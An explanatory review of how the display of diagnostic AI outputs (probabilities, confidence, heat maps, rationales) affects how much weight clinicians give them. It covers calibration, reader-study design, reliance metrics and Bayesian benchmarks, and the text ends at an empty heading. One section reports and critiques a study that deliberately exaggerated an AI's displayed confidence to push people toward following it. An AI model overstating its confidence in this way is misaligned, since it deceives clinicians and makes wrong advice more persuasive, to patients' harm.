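# How the display of probabilities, confidence and explanations changes the weight clinicians give to diagnostic AI

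## What diagnostic AI can show a clinician, and how its influence is measured

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates which disease a patient has from data about them, very often a medical image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a partly automatic reader of cervical smears with neural-network processors as early as 1995, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Much of this software only advises a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis, so the benefit to the patient depends on both how accurate the AI is and how the clinician uses its output.

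The output format, meaning the form in which the software presents its result, may affect what the clinician does. Researchers ask which formats lead clinicians to accept correct output more often without also leading them to accept wrong output, and why clinicians often discount the AI's probabilities even when those probabilities are good.

### One X-ray, six displays

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a 60-year-old man with a cough. The image shows a hazy patch low in the right lung, and an AI has also processed it. For the same underlying result, the AI's designers could put any of the following on the screen.

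| Output format | What the radiologist sees next to the X-ray |
|---|---|
| Top-one label | Pneumonia |
| Multiclass probabilities | Pneumonia 70%, lung cancer 15%, fluid from heart failure 10%, no disease 5% |
| Displayed confidence | Pneumonia, with the words "moderate confidence" or an amber bar |
| Saliency map (heat map) | The X-ray again, with a red and yellow glow over the lower right lung |
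| Similar cases | Four old X-rays with known diagnoses: three of pneumonia, one of lung cancer |
| Written rationale | Two sentences on the patch, its blurred edge and the absence of a distinct mass |

The list of probabilities includes the 15% for cancer, which might lead the radiologist to order a follow-up scan, but the label omits it. Displayed confidence is any number, word or colour that tells the clinician how sure the AI is, though a word like "moderate" may not correspond to any particular rate of being right. A heat map marks the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It gives no probability, and the AI can highlight the right patch of lung and still be wrong about the disease. Similar cases let the radiologist compare images by eye. A written rationale, now usually generated by a language model, gives reasons she can check against the image, but it may read just as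 smoothly when the diagnosis is wrong.

Real products mix these formats, and small choices within a format may matter too. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious regions on images, lists factors that may affect a clinician's performance, including the marks' size, shape, outline, number and distance from the abnormality. It also lists when the marks appear, which can be from the start or only after the clinician's own reading.

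### Calibration and accuracy

How much attention the 70% deserves depends on whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 patients the AI rates at 70% have pneumonia. The figures below, also invented, compare the calibration of two AIs.

| Probability of pneumonia shown | Patients per 100 who have it: calibrated AI | Patients per 100 who have it: overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 |
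| 30% | 31 | 40 |
| 70% | 69 | 60 |
| 90% | 91 | 75 |

A reliability diagram plots how often the AI is right against how confident it is, and departures from the diagonal show miscalibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses these diagrams because they cover the whole range of confidence, whereas a single summary score can hide miscalibration at one end of it.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose an engineer relabels the overconfident AI's outputs so that 90% becomes 75%, 70% becomes 60%, and so on. The AI is now calibrated, but every patient who was above 50% is still above it, so no diagnosis has changed. An AI that gives every patient a 20% probability of pneumonia, in a clinic where 20% of patients have it, is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it.

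*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy, was often the most effective. It divides a network's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. Some later designs, however, combined high accuracy with good calibration in a 2021 comparison cited by *VOLTA* (2026).

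### Reader studies and their biases

Researchers use reader studies to measure how a display affects clinicians. Petrick and colleagues at the FDA define these as studies in which readers, such as radiologists, interpret images for a set clinical task and give an objective judgement, for instance a rating of how likely a disease is. They distinguish this sharply from a questionnaire on whether clinicians like a feature. Researchers usually compare readings made with and without the AI against a reference diagnosis, and they arrange this comparison in several ways.

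In a second-look study, the clinician reads a case alone, records an answer, then sees the AI's output for the same case and may revise. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found this design in 22 of 110 published imaging experiments. Remembering the image does no harm here, since it is still on the screen, but the clinician also gets a second chance to think. A radiologist who looks twice will catch some of her own mistakes without AI, and the measured effect of the AI includes those corrections. Two formats can still be compared fairly if both include the second look. But the design only represents work in which the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output. When a product shows its marks from the start, the radiologist never forms an opinion without them, and *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*,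 a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, notes that she cannot "unsee" them.

The FDA recommends a crossover design for products of that kind, according to *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*. The same clinicians read the same cases twice, once with the AI and once without it, four weeks apart so that they have time to forget the cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, sixteen readers each read 30 prostate MRI scans, half with the AI and half without, and swapped the halves four weeks later. Because of the swap, anything the readers remembered helped both conditions about equally.

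Many crossover studies control less well for memory and reading order. Among 68 experiments that were or might have been open to memory bias, Haygood and colleagues found a median gap of 14 days, and in 15 of them every reader met at least one condition at the same point in the order. A fixed order can bias the result. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, the session with AI came a month after the session without it, so any leftover memory would favor the AI. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, all three radiologists read with AI marks first, which would favor the unaided reading. A longer gap doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, readers may recall difficult cases for a long time, and their own diagnostic criteria can shift over a long interval. Crossovers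 are also weak evidence of who changed their mind, because the same radiologist can call the same image differently on two days for no reason, and a crossover can't distinguish that from the influence of the AI.

The remaining option is to randomly assign clinicians to separate groups and show each group one format. No clinician sees a case twice, so neither memory of a case nor the order of formats can affect the results. However, the groups may differ in skill by chance, and with a dozen radiologists in each, that difference could easily be as large as the effect of a format. Some experimenters therefore combine the designs and have each randomised group judge cases first without the AI and then with it.

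Petrick and colleagues note that the case sets in these studies often contain far more disease than a clinic would see, and that readers often get the image without the patient's history. Adding sick patients does not change sensitivity or specificity, but it makes the AI's probabilities poorly calibrated. Suppose one patient in ten at a clinic has pneumonia, and the AI is correct that 70% of the patients it marked "70%" have it. If researchers build a test set in which half the patients have pneumonia, and change nothing else, about 95% of the patients marked "70%" will have it. A radiologist in that study who treats the displayed number as exact gives the AI too little weight.

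### Adoption, resistance and the net gain

The measures that separate good influence from bad come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Their method needs the person's own answer before the advice arrives. Without it, a correct final diagnosis might come from well-judged use of the AI, or the clinician might have given the same diagnosis anyway. With the first answer, the advice and the final answer each either right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI merely confirms what the person already thought, because nobody can tell there who relied on whom. The other four yield two rates:

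- Adoption of correct advice: of the cases in which the clinician was wrong alone and the AI was right, the share in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer. (Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.)
- Resistance to wrong advice: of the cases in which the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong, the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer. (Their term is relative self-reliance.)

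A clinician who always follows the AI scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignores it scores the reverse. Scoring high on both takes some ability to tell good advice from bad. Harmful deference is the failure of resistance, in which a clinician gives up a correct judgement because the AI's answer differs.

For a yes/no diagnosis the two rates determine how much the AI helps. If clinician and AI agree, the clinician has no reason to switch, so accuracy can change only where they disagree:

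**net gain = P(AI right, clinician wrong) × adoption − P(AI wrong, clinician right) × (1 − resistance)**

In an invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays for pneumonia and, working alone, is right on 800. The AI is right on 150 of the 200 she gets wrong, and wrong on 100 of the 800 she gets right. The hospital tries two formats for displaying the AI's output.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
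| Adoption of correct advice | 40% | 80% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 90% | 60% |
| Errors corrected, of 150 | 60 | 120 |
| Correct answers abandoned, of 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct after seeing the AI, of 1,000 | 850 | 880 |

The radiologist is three percentage points more accurate with format B, but she also abandons a correct diagnosis in four times as many patients. Format B's advantage in accuracy depends on the mix of cases. At another hospital, the AI might be right in only 60 of the cases she gets wrong. If everything else stayed the same, including the radiologist's two rates, format A would then be better, with a net gain of 14 correct diagnoses (24 minus 10) compared with 8 for format B (48 minus 40).

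The identity is fairly accurate on real counts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. In 171 of 736 decisions the physician was wrong and the model right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110, an adoption of 64.3%. In 48 the physician was right and the model wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31, a resistance of 64.6%. From these counts, the identity predicts 93 more correct decisions, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%. The difference comes from six decisions in which the physician and the model were both right, but the physician then switched to a wrong answer. The identity ignores such switches, which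 are possible on multiple-choice questions.

The same data include a real example of format B. Adoption was 76.9% when physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, and 34.0% when they saw no support. Resistance was 34.8% with perceived support and 92.0% without it. The resistance comparison is based on only 48 decisions, and physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have found the sources convincing because they already leaned towards the answer. The study also had no group without the model, so it can't show how much of the overall gain came from a second look alone.

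### Why trust ratings and average accuracy fall short

Asking clinicians how far they trust a display is easier than measuring how much they rely on it, but the answers may not show their reliance. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In their experiment, 200 lay people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI, and one randomised group also saw the words that had weighed most in the AI's classification. That group adopted correct advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% in the other group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Resistance to incorrect advice hardly differed (69.5% and 71.9%). Trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.40 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without, so the ratings alone would have suggested that highlighting had no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*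 (2026) reports that people's self-reported reliance on an AI predicted how often they followed it, but accounted for only 18% of the variation. Even a perfect prediction of how often people follow the AI would leave open the first question, which is in which cases they follow it.

Average accuracy is the more respectable measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) report it. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so most of these methods have yet to be shown to work with clinicians. As the table above shows, average accuracy combines corrected errors and abandoned correct answers into one figure, which hides how often each occurred. Pooled scores of "appropriate" reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons,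 with no sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If an AI is right more often than wrong, people can raise the score by following all its advice slightly more often.

An average effect of zero is just as hard to interpret. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average. That result alone could mean that the radiologists ignored the AI, or that they followed both its good and bad advice and the effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues also studied how the radiologists' beliefs changed, which allowed them to conclude that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

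Measures of adoption and resistance also miss changes in a clinician's estimate that don't change the diagnosis. Suppose the radiologist with the hazy X-ray thinks pneumonia is 20% likely, sees the AI's estimate of 70%, and moves to 40%. She still reports no pneumonia, so she counts as not having adopted the advice, even though her estimate doubled. An experimenter can use Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence, to judge whether she moved far enough, but only after asking for her probability both before and after she sees the AI's.

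## How much weight an AI probability deserves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an ideal reader would reach after seeing both the X-ray and the AI's output. The calculation is easiest in log-odds. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39.

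### The benchmark

Before she sees the AI's output, the radiologist has a probability of her own. The output is one more piece of evidence, and its strength is a likelihood ratio: how many times more often the AI gives this output to patients with pneumonia than to patients without it. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by that ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

**final log-odds = the clinician's own log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output, given what she has already seen**

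Suppose 20% of the patients at her clinic have pneumonia, the AI shows 70% for this patient, and she alone would say 30%. A calibrated AI with no information about the patient would show the base rate, 20%, which is −1.39 in log-odds. It shows 70%, which is 0.85, so its evidence is worth the difference, 2.23 units. Her own 30% is −0.85. If the two sources are independent, the sum is 1.39, or 80%. (In plain odds, her 3 to 7 times 9⅓ is 4 to 1.)

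The answer is higher than both 30% and 70% because her 30% is above the base rate, which means she too found some sign of pneumonia. If she split the difference and said 50%, she would be treating her own reading as evidence against the disease.

"Independent" here means that, among patients who have pneumonia, the AI's number is no higher when the radiologist is suspicious than when she isn't, and that the same is true among patients who don't have it. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray will rarely meet this condition, because the hazy patch that raised her estimate probably raised the AI's too. The table shows how the right answer changes with the overlap in their evidence.

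| What the AI's output adds to her reading | Log-odds added | Right final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she has already used all of the AI's evidence | 0 | 30% |
| Half of its evidence | 1.12 | 57% |
| Enough to replace her reading: the AI has already used all of her evidence | 1.69 | 70% |
| All of its evidence: the sources are independent | 2.23 | 80% |

Some discounting is therefore correct. The right amount depends on how much the AI adds to what the individual clinician already knows, which can't be determined from the AI's accuracy alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes ways to measure that addition, both over all cases and for a single prediction. It also reports that teams improved more over the human working alone when the AI had more information that the human lacked.

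### Two weights and two kinds of mistake

Real clinicians may not add the terms correctly. Agarwal and colleagues describe their mistakes with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 for studying how people update beliefs:

**reported log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × (the clinician's own log-odds)**

An ideal clinician has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. If b is smaller than d, the clinician gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88 for the radiologists in their study. If b is larger than d, she gives the AI's evidence too much relative weight, which they call automation bias. If b and d are equal but below 1, she favours neither source, but her probability stays too close to 50%.

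A separate mistake, called signal dependence neglect, concerns the likelihood ratio itself. A clinician may use the full 2.23 units as if the AI had looked at something she hadn't, although both looked at the same image.

The two mistakes can cancel out. If a radiologist ignores an overlap of one half but also gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she ends at 57%, which is exactly right. The same 57% would be far too low if the sources were independent. An experimenter therefore needs an estimate of the overlap, as well as her final number, to tell whether she discounted the AI wrongly.

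Agarwal and colleagues proved two propositions about when these mistakes make AI assistance harmful. In their model, the clinician recommends treatment or follow-up once her odds pass a threshold, and the probability she assigns without AI is correct.

By the first proposition, under-weighting the AI can't make a clinician's decisions worse than having no AI, provided she allows properly for overlap and has d = 1. She moves in the right direction but not far enough. If she still crosses the threshold, an ideal reader, who moves further in the same direction, would cross it too. So every change she makes to a decision is correct, and her only errors from under-weighting are the changes she fails to make.

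That guarantee disappears when b is above 1. Suppose a clinician starts at 30%, would treat above 50%, and the AI's evidence is worth 0.5 units. Her estimate should rise to 41%, but with b = 2 it reaches 54%, and she treats a patient she should not have treated. The guarantee also disappears when d differs from 1, provided the two errors are not equally harmful. If she would order a scan above 33% and has d = 0.5, an output that adds no evidence still moves her from 30% to 40%, and she orders the scan.

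The second proposition is that, for any positive b and d, a clinician who ignores dependence can do worse with the AI than without it, because she may move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is again 20%, a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 60% because of an obvious patch, and the AI shows 40%. If she treats the AI's output as independent of her own reading, she raises her estimate to 80%, because 40% is double the base rate. But the AI usually shows more than 40% for patients with a patch like that, so this output is mildly reassuring and should have lowered her estimate. If she reserves an invasive test for patients above 70%, she now orders it by mistake.

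A small b shortens such wrong moves, so fewer of them would change a decision. A general habit of discounting the AI may offer some protection to a clinician who can't judge the overlap. But this remedy is crude, because it also shrinks her response to the outputs that should have changed her mind.

### Why calibration over all cases is not enough

Among all patients to whom a calibrated AI assigns a 70% probability of disease, about 70% have it. The radiologist wants to know what that probability means for the patient she has examined, at her hospital, and for the decision she has to make.

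The strength of the evidence from a calibrated AI probability depends on the base rate. Where 20% of patients have pneumonia, a probability of 70% raises the log-odds of pneumonia by 2.23. Where 60% have it, the same probability raises them by only 0.44, and where 80% have it, 70% is evidence against pneumonia. The screen may not show the base rate, so the clinician has to know it.

Moving the AI to a clinic with a different base rate miscalibrates its probabilities, just as adding sick patients to a test set does. If the base rate falls from 20% to 5% and the disease looks the same on the X-rays, the evidence is still worth 2.23 units, but only 33% of the patients marked 70% now have the disease. Rescaling the displayed probabilities to local prevalence would correct this miscalibration, but it would not correct for the overlap between the AI's evidence and the clinician's own reading.

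The relative harm of a false alarm and a missed disease doesn't change the right probability, but it determines how much an error in that probability matters. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from their radiologists' choices that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. That implies a threshold for ordering follow-up at odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. In the worked example with independent sources, a radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight ends at 43% instead of 80%, but she orders the follow-up either way because both are above the threshold. If the decision were about a risky treatment with a threshold of 50%, the same under-weighting would leave the patient untreated.

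### Calibration aligned with the clinician's own confidence

Overlap can also keep a clinician from making the best decisions even when she reads the numbers in the most natural way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule, meaning that if she would treat a patient at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat when either is higher. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and her higher confidence does go with more disease, yet no monotone rule leads to the best decisions available.

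In a hypothetical clinic, the AI gives only two outputs, the radiologist's suspicion is either low or high, and each of the four combinations has 100 patients.

| Patients per 100 who have pneumonia | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's suspicion is low | 20 | 75 |
| Radiologist's suspicion is high | 60 | 45 |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients given an output of 40% have pneumonia, as do 120 of the 200 given 60%. But when the radiologist is suspicious, pneumonia is less common at the higher output. This might happen if old scars raise both her suspicion and the AI's output, so that their agreement is often a shared mistake. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing a case of pneumonia, she should treat the patients she is suspicious about when the output is 40% but not when it is 60%, and nobody would read the display that way. The best monotone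 rule treats everyone except patients with low suspicion and an output of 40%. It gets 260 of the 400 decisions right, compared with 270 for the best possible rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence human-aligned if the true rate of disease never falls when the clinician's confidence and the AI's both stay the same or rise. With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is always optimal. With imperfect alignment, if a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none, the best monotone rule loses at most 2.5 times the largest fall in the disease rate. This bound can be far above the actual loss, so poor alignment need not mean a large loss. In the invented clinic, the largest fall is from 75% to 45%, so the bound allows a loss of 75 percentage points, but the actual loss is 2.5 percentage points.

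Their remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the clinician's confidence. The radiologist first records her suspicion. If it is high, the software shows 60% where it used to show 40%, and 45% where it used to show 60%. The software has already done the benchmark's addition for her, so she should adopt its number. If she blended it with her own estimate, as she should with an ordinary AI probability, she would count her evidence twice. The method requires enough past cases at every level of confidence, and the clinician must record her confidence before seeing the AI's output.

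The evidence that alignment helps is weaker than the theory. In 2023 Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 lay people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. People's confidence rose steadily with the AI's, whatever they had thought before, as a monotone rule predicts. People with advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where alignment was best. But the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers urged caution until someone varied alignment within one task.

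Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran that experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruiting 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could then revise the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the game chose the visible cards differently for each group. In the worst-aligned group, when a pile held more red cards than the AI's probability implied, fewer of the visible cards tended to be red. Among piles with the same AI probability, players therefore tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely. After a bad first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than players in the worst-aligned group, by at least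 15 percentage points.

That gap doesn't show what a new display could achieve, because the groups saw different cards, and a hospital can't choose what evidence its radiologists see. A fourth group provides the relevant comparison, because it saw the same kind of misleading cards as the worst-aligned group but with multicalibrated AI probabilities. Its largest violation of alignment was 0.12, compared with 0.20 in the worst-aligned group, and its players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger improvement from finer recalibration with more data, but have not yet shown one.

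### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people under-weight the AI's evidence, a designer could also overstate that evidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using the same four kinds of task. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. People didn't revise their answer about half the time after seeing it. The researchers used these data to train one model to predict whether a person would revise, and another to predict by how much.

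They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make the simulated people most accurate. The distortion could stretch the AI's log-odds away from zero by a factor α and push them further by a constant β, but could not change which answer the AI rated more likely. With β = 1, for example, the display never shows less than 73% for that answer. The best β was large, so people saw substantial confidence even when the AI's original probability was close to 50%.

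Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the exaggerated numbers on real participants. They randomly assigned about 50 Americans per task to honest or exaggerated advice, and accuracy was higher with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. With the same exaggeration, British participants' accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

However, the conditions favoured exaggeration. The AI answered 78% to 90% of questions correctly and unaided participants 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more would have raised their accuracy. In the simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, which the reported gains in average accuracy would not show. A radiologist about as accurate as her software might gain nothing and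 follow wrong advice more often.

One objection to exaggerating the AI's probability is that it misleads anyone who reads the number correctly. In the worked example with independent sources, a radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight arrives at 57% instead of the correct 80%. The display would have to show 96% instead of 70% to bring her to 80%. A colleague who gives the AI its proper weight would see the same 96% and arrive at 97%.

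Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead the user, but say they don't propose the method for practical use and wanted to show that designers should model the human as well as the AI. Later in the paper, however, they describe the distortion as a nudge that helps people absorb what a number means, and argue that it could work in practice given an accurate model of the user.

Such a model would be hard to get for clinicians. Radiologists differ from one another, and a number tuned to one of them may reach a surgeon who takes it at face value. Clinicians also learn from feedback. The participants received none on individual questions, but a radiologist who finds over several months that "96%" cases turn out to be pneumonia 70% of the time may start to discount all the numbers, including the accurate ones. Multicalibration doesn't have this drawback, because its numbers remain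 accurate for the clinician who sees them. But it doesn't help someone who under-weights every number, including multicalibrated ones.

### Under-weighting and poor discrimination

Exaggeration can only help if clinicians follow the AI too rarely. They may instead follow it often enough but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate the losses caused by these two problems. They note that in earlier studies, people with AI advice often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. But much of their loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

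Guo and colleagues consider only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the share of these in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person's performance with that of two ideal readers. The first follows the AI whenever that gives the better chance of being right. The second judges each case equally well but must follow the AI as often as the real person did. The gap between the two ideal readers is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second ideal reader and the real person is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

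In the invented example of a radiologist with 1,000 X-rays and two display formats, she and the AI disagreed on 250 X-rays, and the AI was right on 150 of them. Suppose an ideal reader could use the available clues to sort the 250 disagreements into a group of 150, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and a group of 100, where it is right only 15% of the time.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
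| Disagreements in which she follows the AI, of 250 | 70 | 160 |
| Her correct diagnoses, of 1,000 | 850 | 880 |
| Correct for an ideal reader who follows the AI equally often | 856 | 913 |
| Correct for an ideal reader who is free to choose | 920 | 920 |
| Lost by following the AI too rarely or too often | 64 | 7 |
| Lost by following it in the wrong cases | 6 | 33 |

With format A, the radiologist chooses well which AI outputs to follow but follows far too few, so a display that exaggerates the AI's confidence might help. With format B, she follows the AI 64% of the time, close to the ideal 60%, and falls short mainly because she can't tell which outputs to trust. Exaggerated confidence would do little to help with that. The AI alone would get 850 diagnoses right. She does no better than that with format A, but with format B she gets 30 more right, out of the 70 more that an ideal combination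 would add.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments and in each found sources of loss that were missing from the original interpretation. The method is limited for diagnostic probabilities because it lets the ideal reader choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, whereas the benchmark in log-odds can combine a 30% and a 70% into an 80% that neither source gave. It also needs an estimate of how well an ideal reader could do, and in radiology that estimate depends on which clues the researchers manage to record.

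Guo and colleagues add that explanations of the AI's output do not change the ideal reader's score, because they only rework information already in the case and the recommendation. No radiologist, however, extracts all the information in an image as the ideal reader does, so a heat map or written rationale may still help radiologists judge when to follow the AI.

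## Experiments that measure how far radiologists move toward an AI probability

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford University's health system to measure how far an AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies that serve US hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools before.

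### How the experiment worked

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a separate probability for each finding on a list. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because one patient can have several findings.

Each case appeared in one of four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three together. The history contained the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless she had ruled the finding out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white or hazy) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

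No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so Agarwal and colleagues based their reference on the judgment of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The five read all 324 cases with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, none of them twice |
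| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

The estimates of the AI's average effects use data from all three designs. Only designs 2 and 3 show how the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the estimates of b and d come from 68 of the 227 radiologists.

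### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's probability with an unaided radiologist's raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologist's probability added information that the AI's lacked.

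Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 21 percentage points away from the AI's. Seeing the AI's probability cut that distance by 18.3%, or about 4 points. But their distance from the panel's answer barely changed, increasing by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4% closer to the panel. Reading with the AI took about 4% longer.

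On average, gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but their estimates and follow-up decisions became worse when it gave a mid-range probability. Very few X-rays had AI probabilities above 80%, so the effect there is uncertain. A radiologist who used the AI's evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average in any of these ranges, since she could always leave her estimate unchanged.

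Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker, because the study sorted cases by the same unaided readings it used as the comparison. A radiologist whose first reading is unusually good by chance will tend to do worse on the next one, with or without AI. Sorting the cases by the AI's output avoids this problem.

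### The estimated weights

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 to their own log-odds (d). An ideal reader would give both a weight of 1. Chance variation in a single reading could distort these estimates, so Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to help estimate what each radiologist had seen.

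In the earlier example, the base rate is 20%, the radiologist's own estimate is 30% and the AI's probability is 70%. She would use 0.58 of the AI's 2.23 units of evidence, and her own log-odds would shrink from −0.85 to −0.75. The sum is −0.17, or a probability of 46%. An ideal reader would reach 80% if the two sources were independent. She would be right to stop at 46% only if about 30% of the AI's evidence were new to her.

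Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which differ in how radiologists handle overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. In the first, radiologists treat the two as independent. In the second, they allow for overlap on the finding in question, and in the third, they also take account of the patient's other findings. The first version fitted the data clearly better than the others. In all three, radiologists gave less weight to the AI (b between 0.25 and 0.53) than to their own view (d between 0.88 and 1.02).

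Because radiologists ignore overlap, a middling AI output can do harm even when they give it little weight. In the earlier example, a radiologist who puts the probability of disease at 60% sees an AI output of 40% and wrongly takes it as a sign of disease because it is above the base rate of 20%. The measured weights would move her up to 65%.

The same error is smaller for patients who look healthy. If she had put pneumonia at 10% and seen the same 40%, she would move to 16% under the measured weights. If the AI typically shows about 40% for X-rays she puts at 10%, its output adds no information and she should stay at 10%. In the experiment, when the AI showed between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities than they did without it, whereas the estimated ideal reader would have reported lower ones.

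Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to a radiologist who otherwise updated perfectly.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's answer, observed | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer | 20.8 points closer |
| Moves her the right way, but further than it should | 52.4% | 3.2 points further | 1.0 point closer |
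| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further | 8.5 points closer |

The gains and losses occur where the theory predicts, and they nearly cancel out. However, the fitted model predicts smaller changes than those observed. In the top row, for instance, it predicts 1.8 points closer, compared with the observed 9.5. The sorting again uses the unaided reading, so some of the excess may be chance variation between two readings of the same X-ray.

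The low weight on the AI is less certain than the average result, because it depends on accepting the radiologists' own probabilities as reported. Those probabilities were high, averaging 23% for findings that the panel judged present in about 15% of cases. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match the panel, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. They describe their results as robust to recalibration, and the version that ignores overlap still fits best. But with nearly equal weights, the radiologists seem to respond too weakly to all evidence, including their own, rather than being especially reluctant to use the AI. If the radiologist's 30% were a recalibrated figure, these weights would move her to 69% instead of 46%.

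### Whether the displayed probabilities were calibrated

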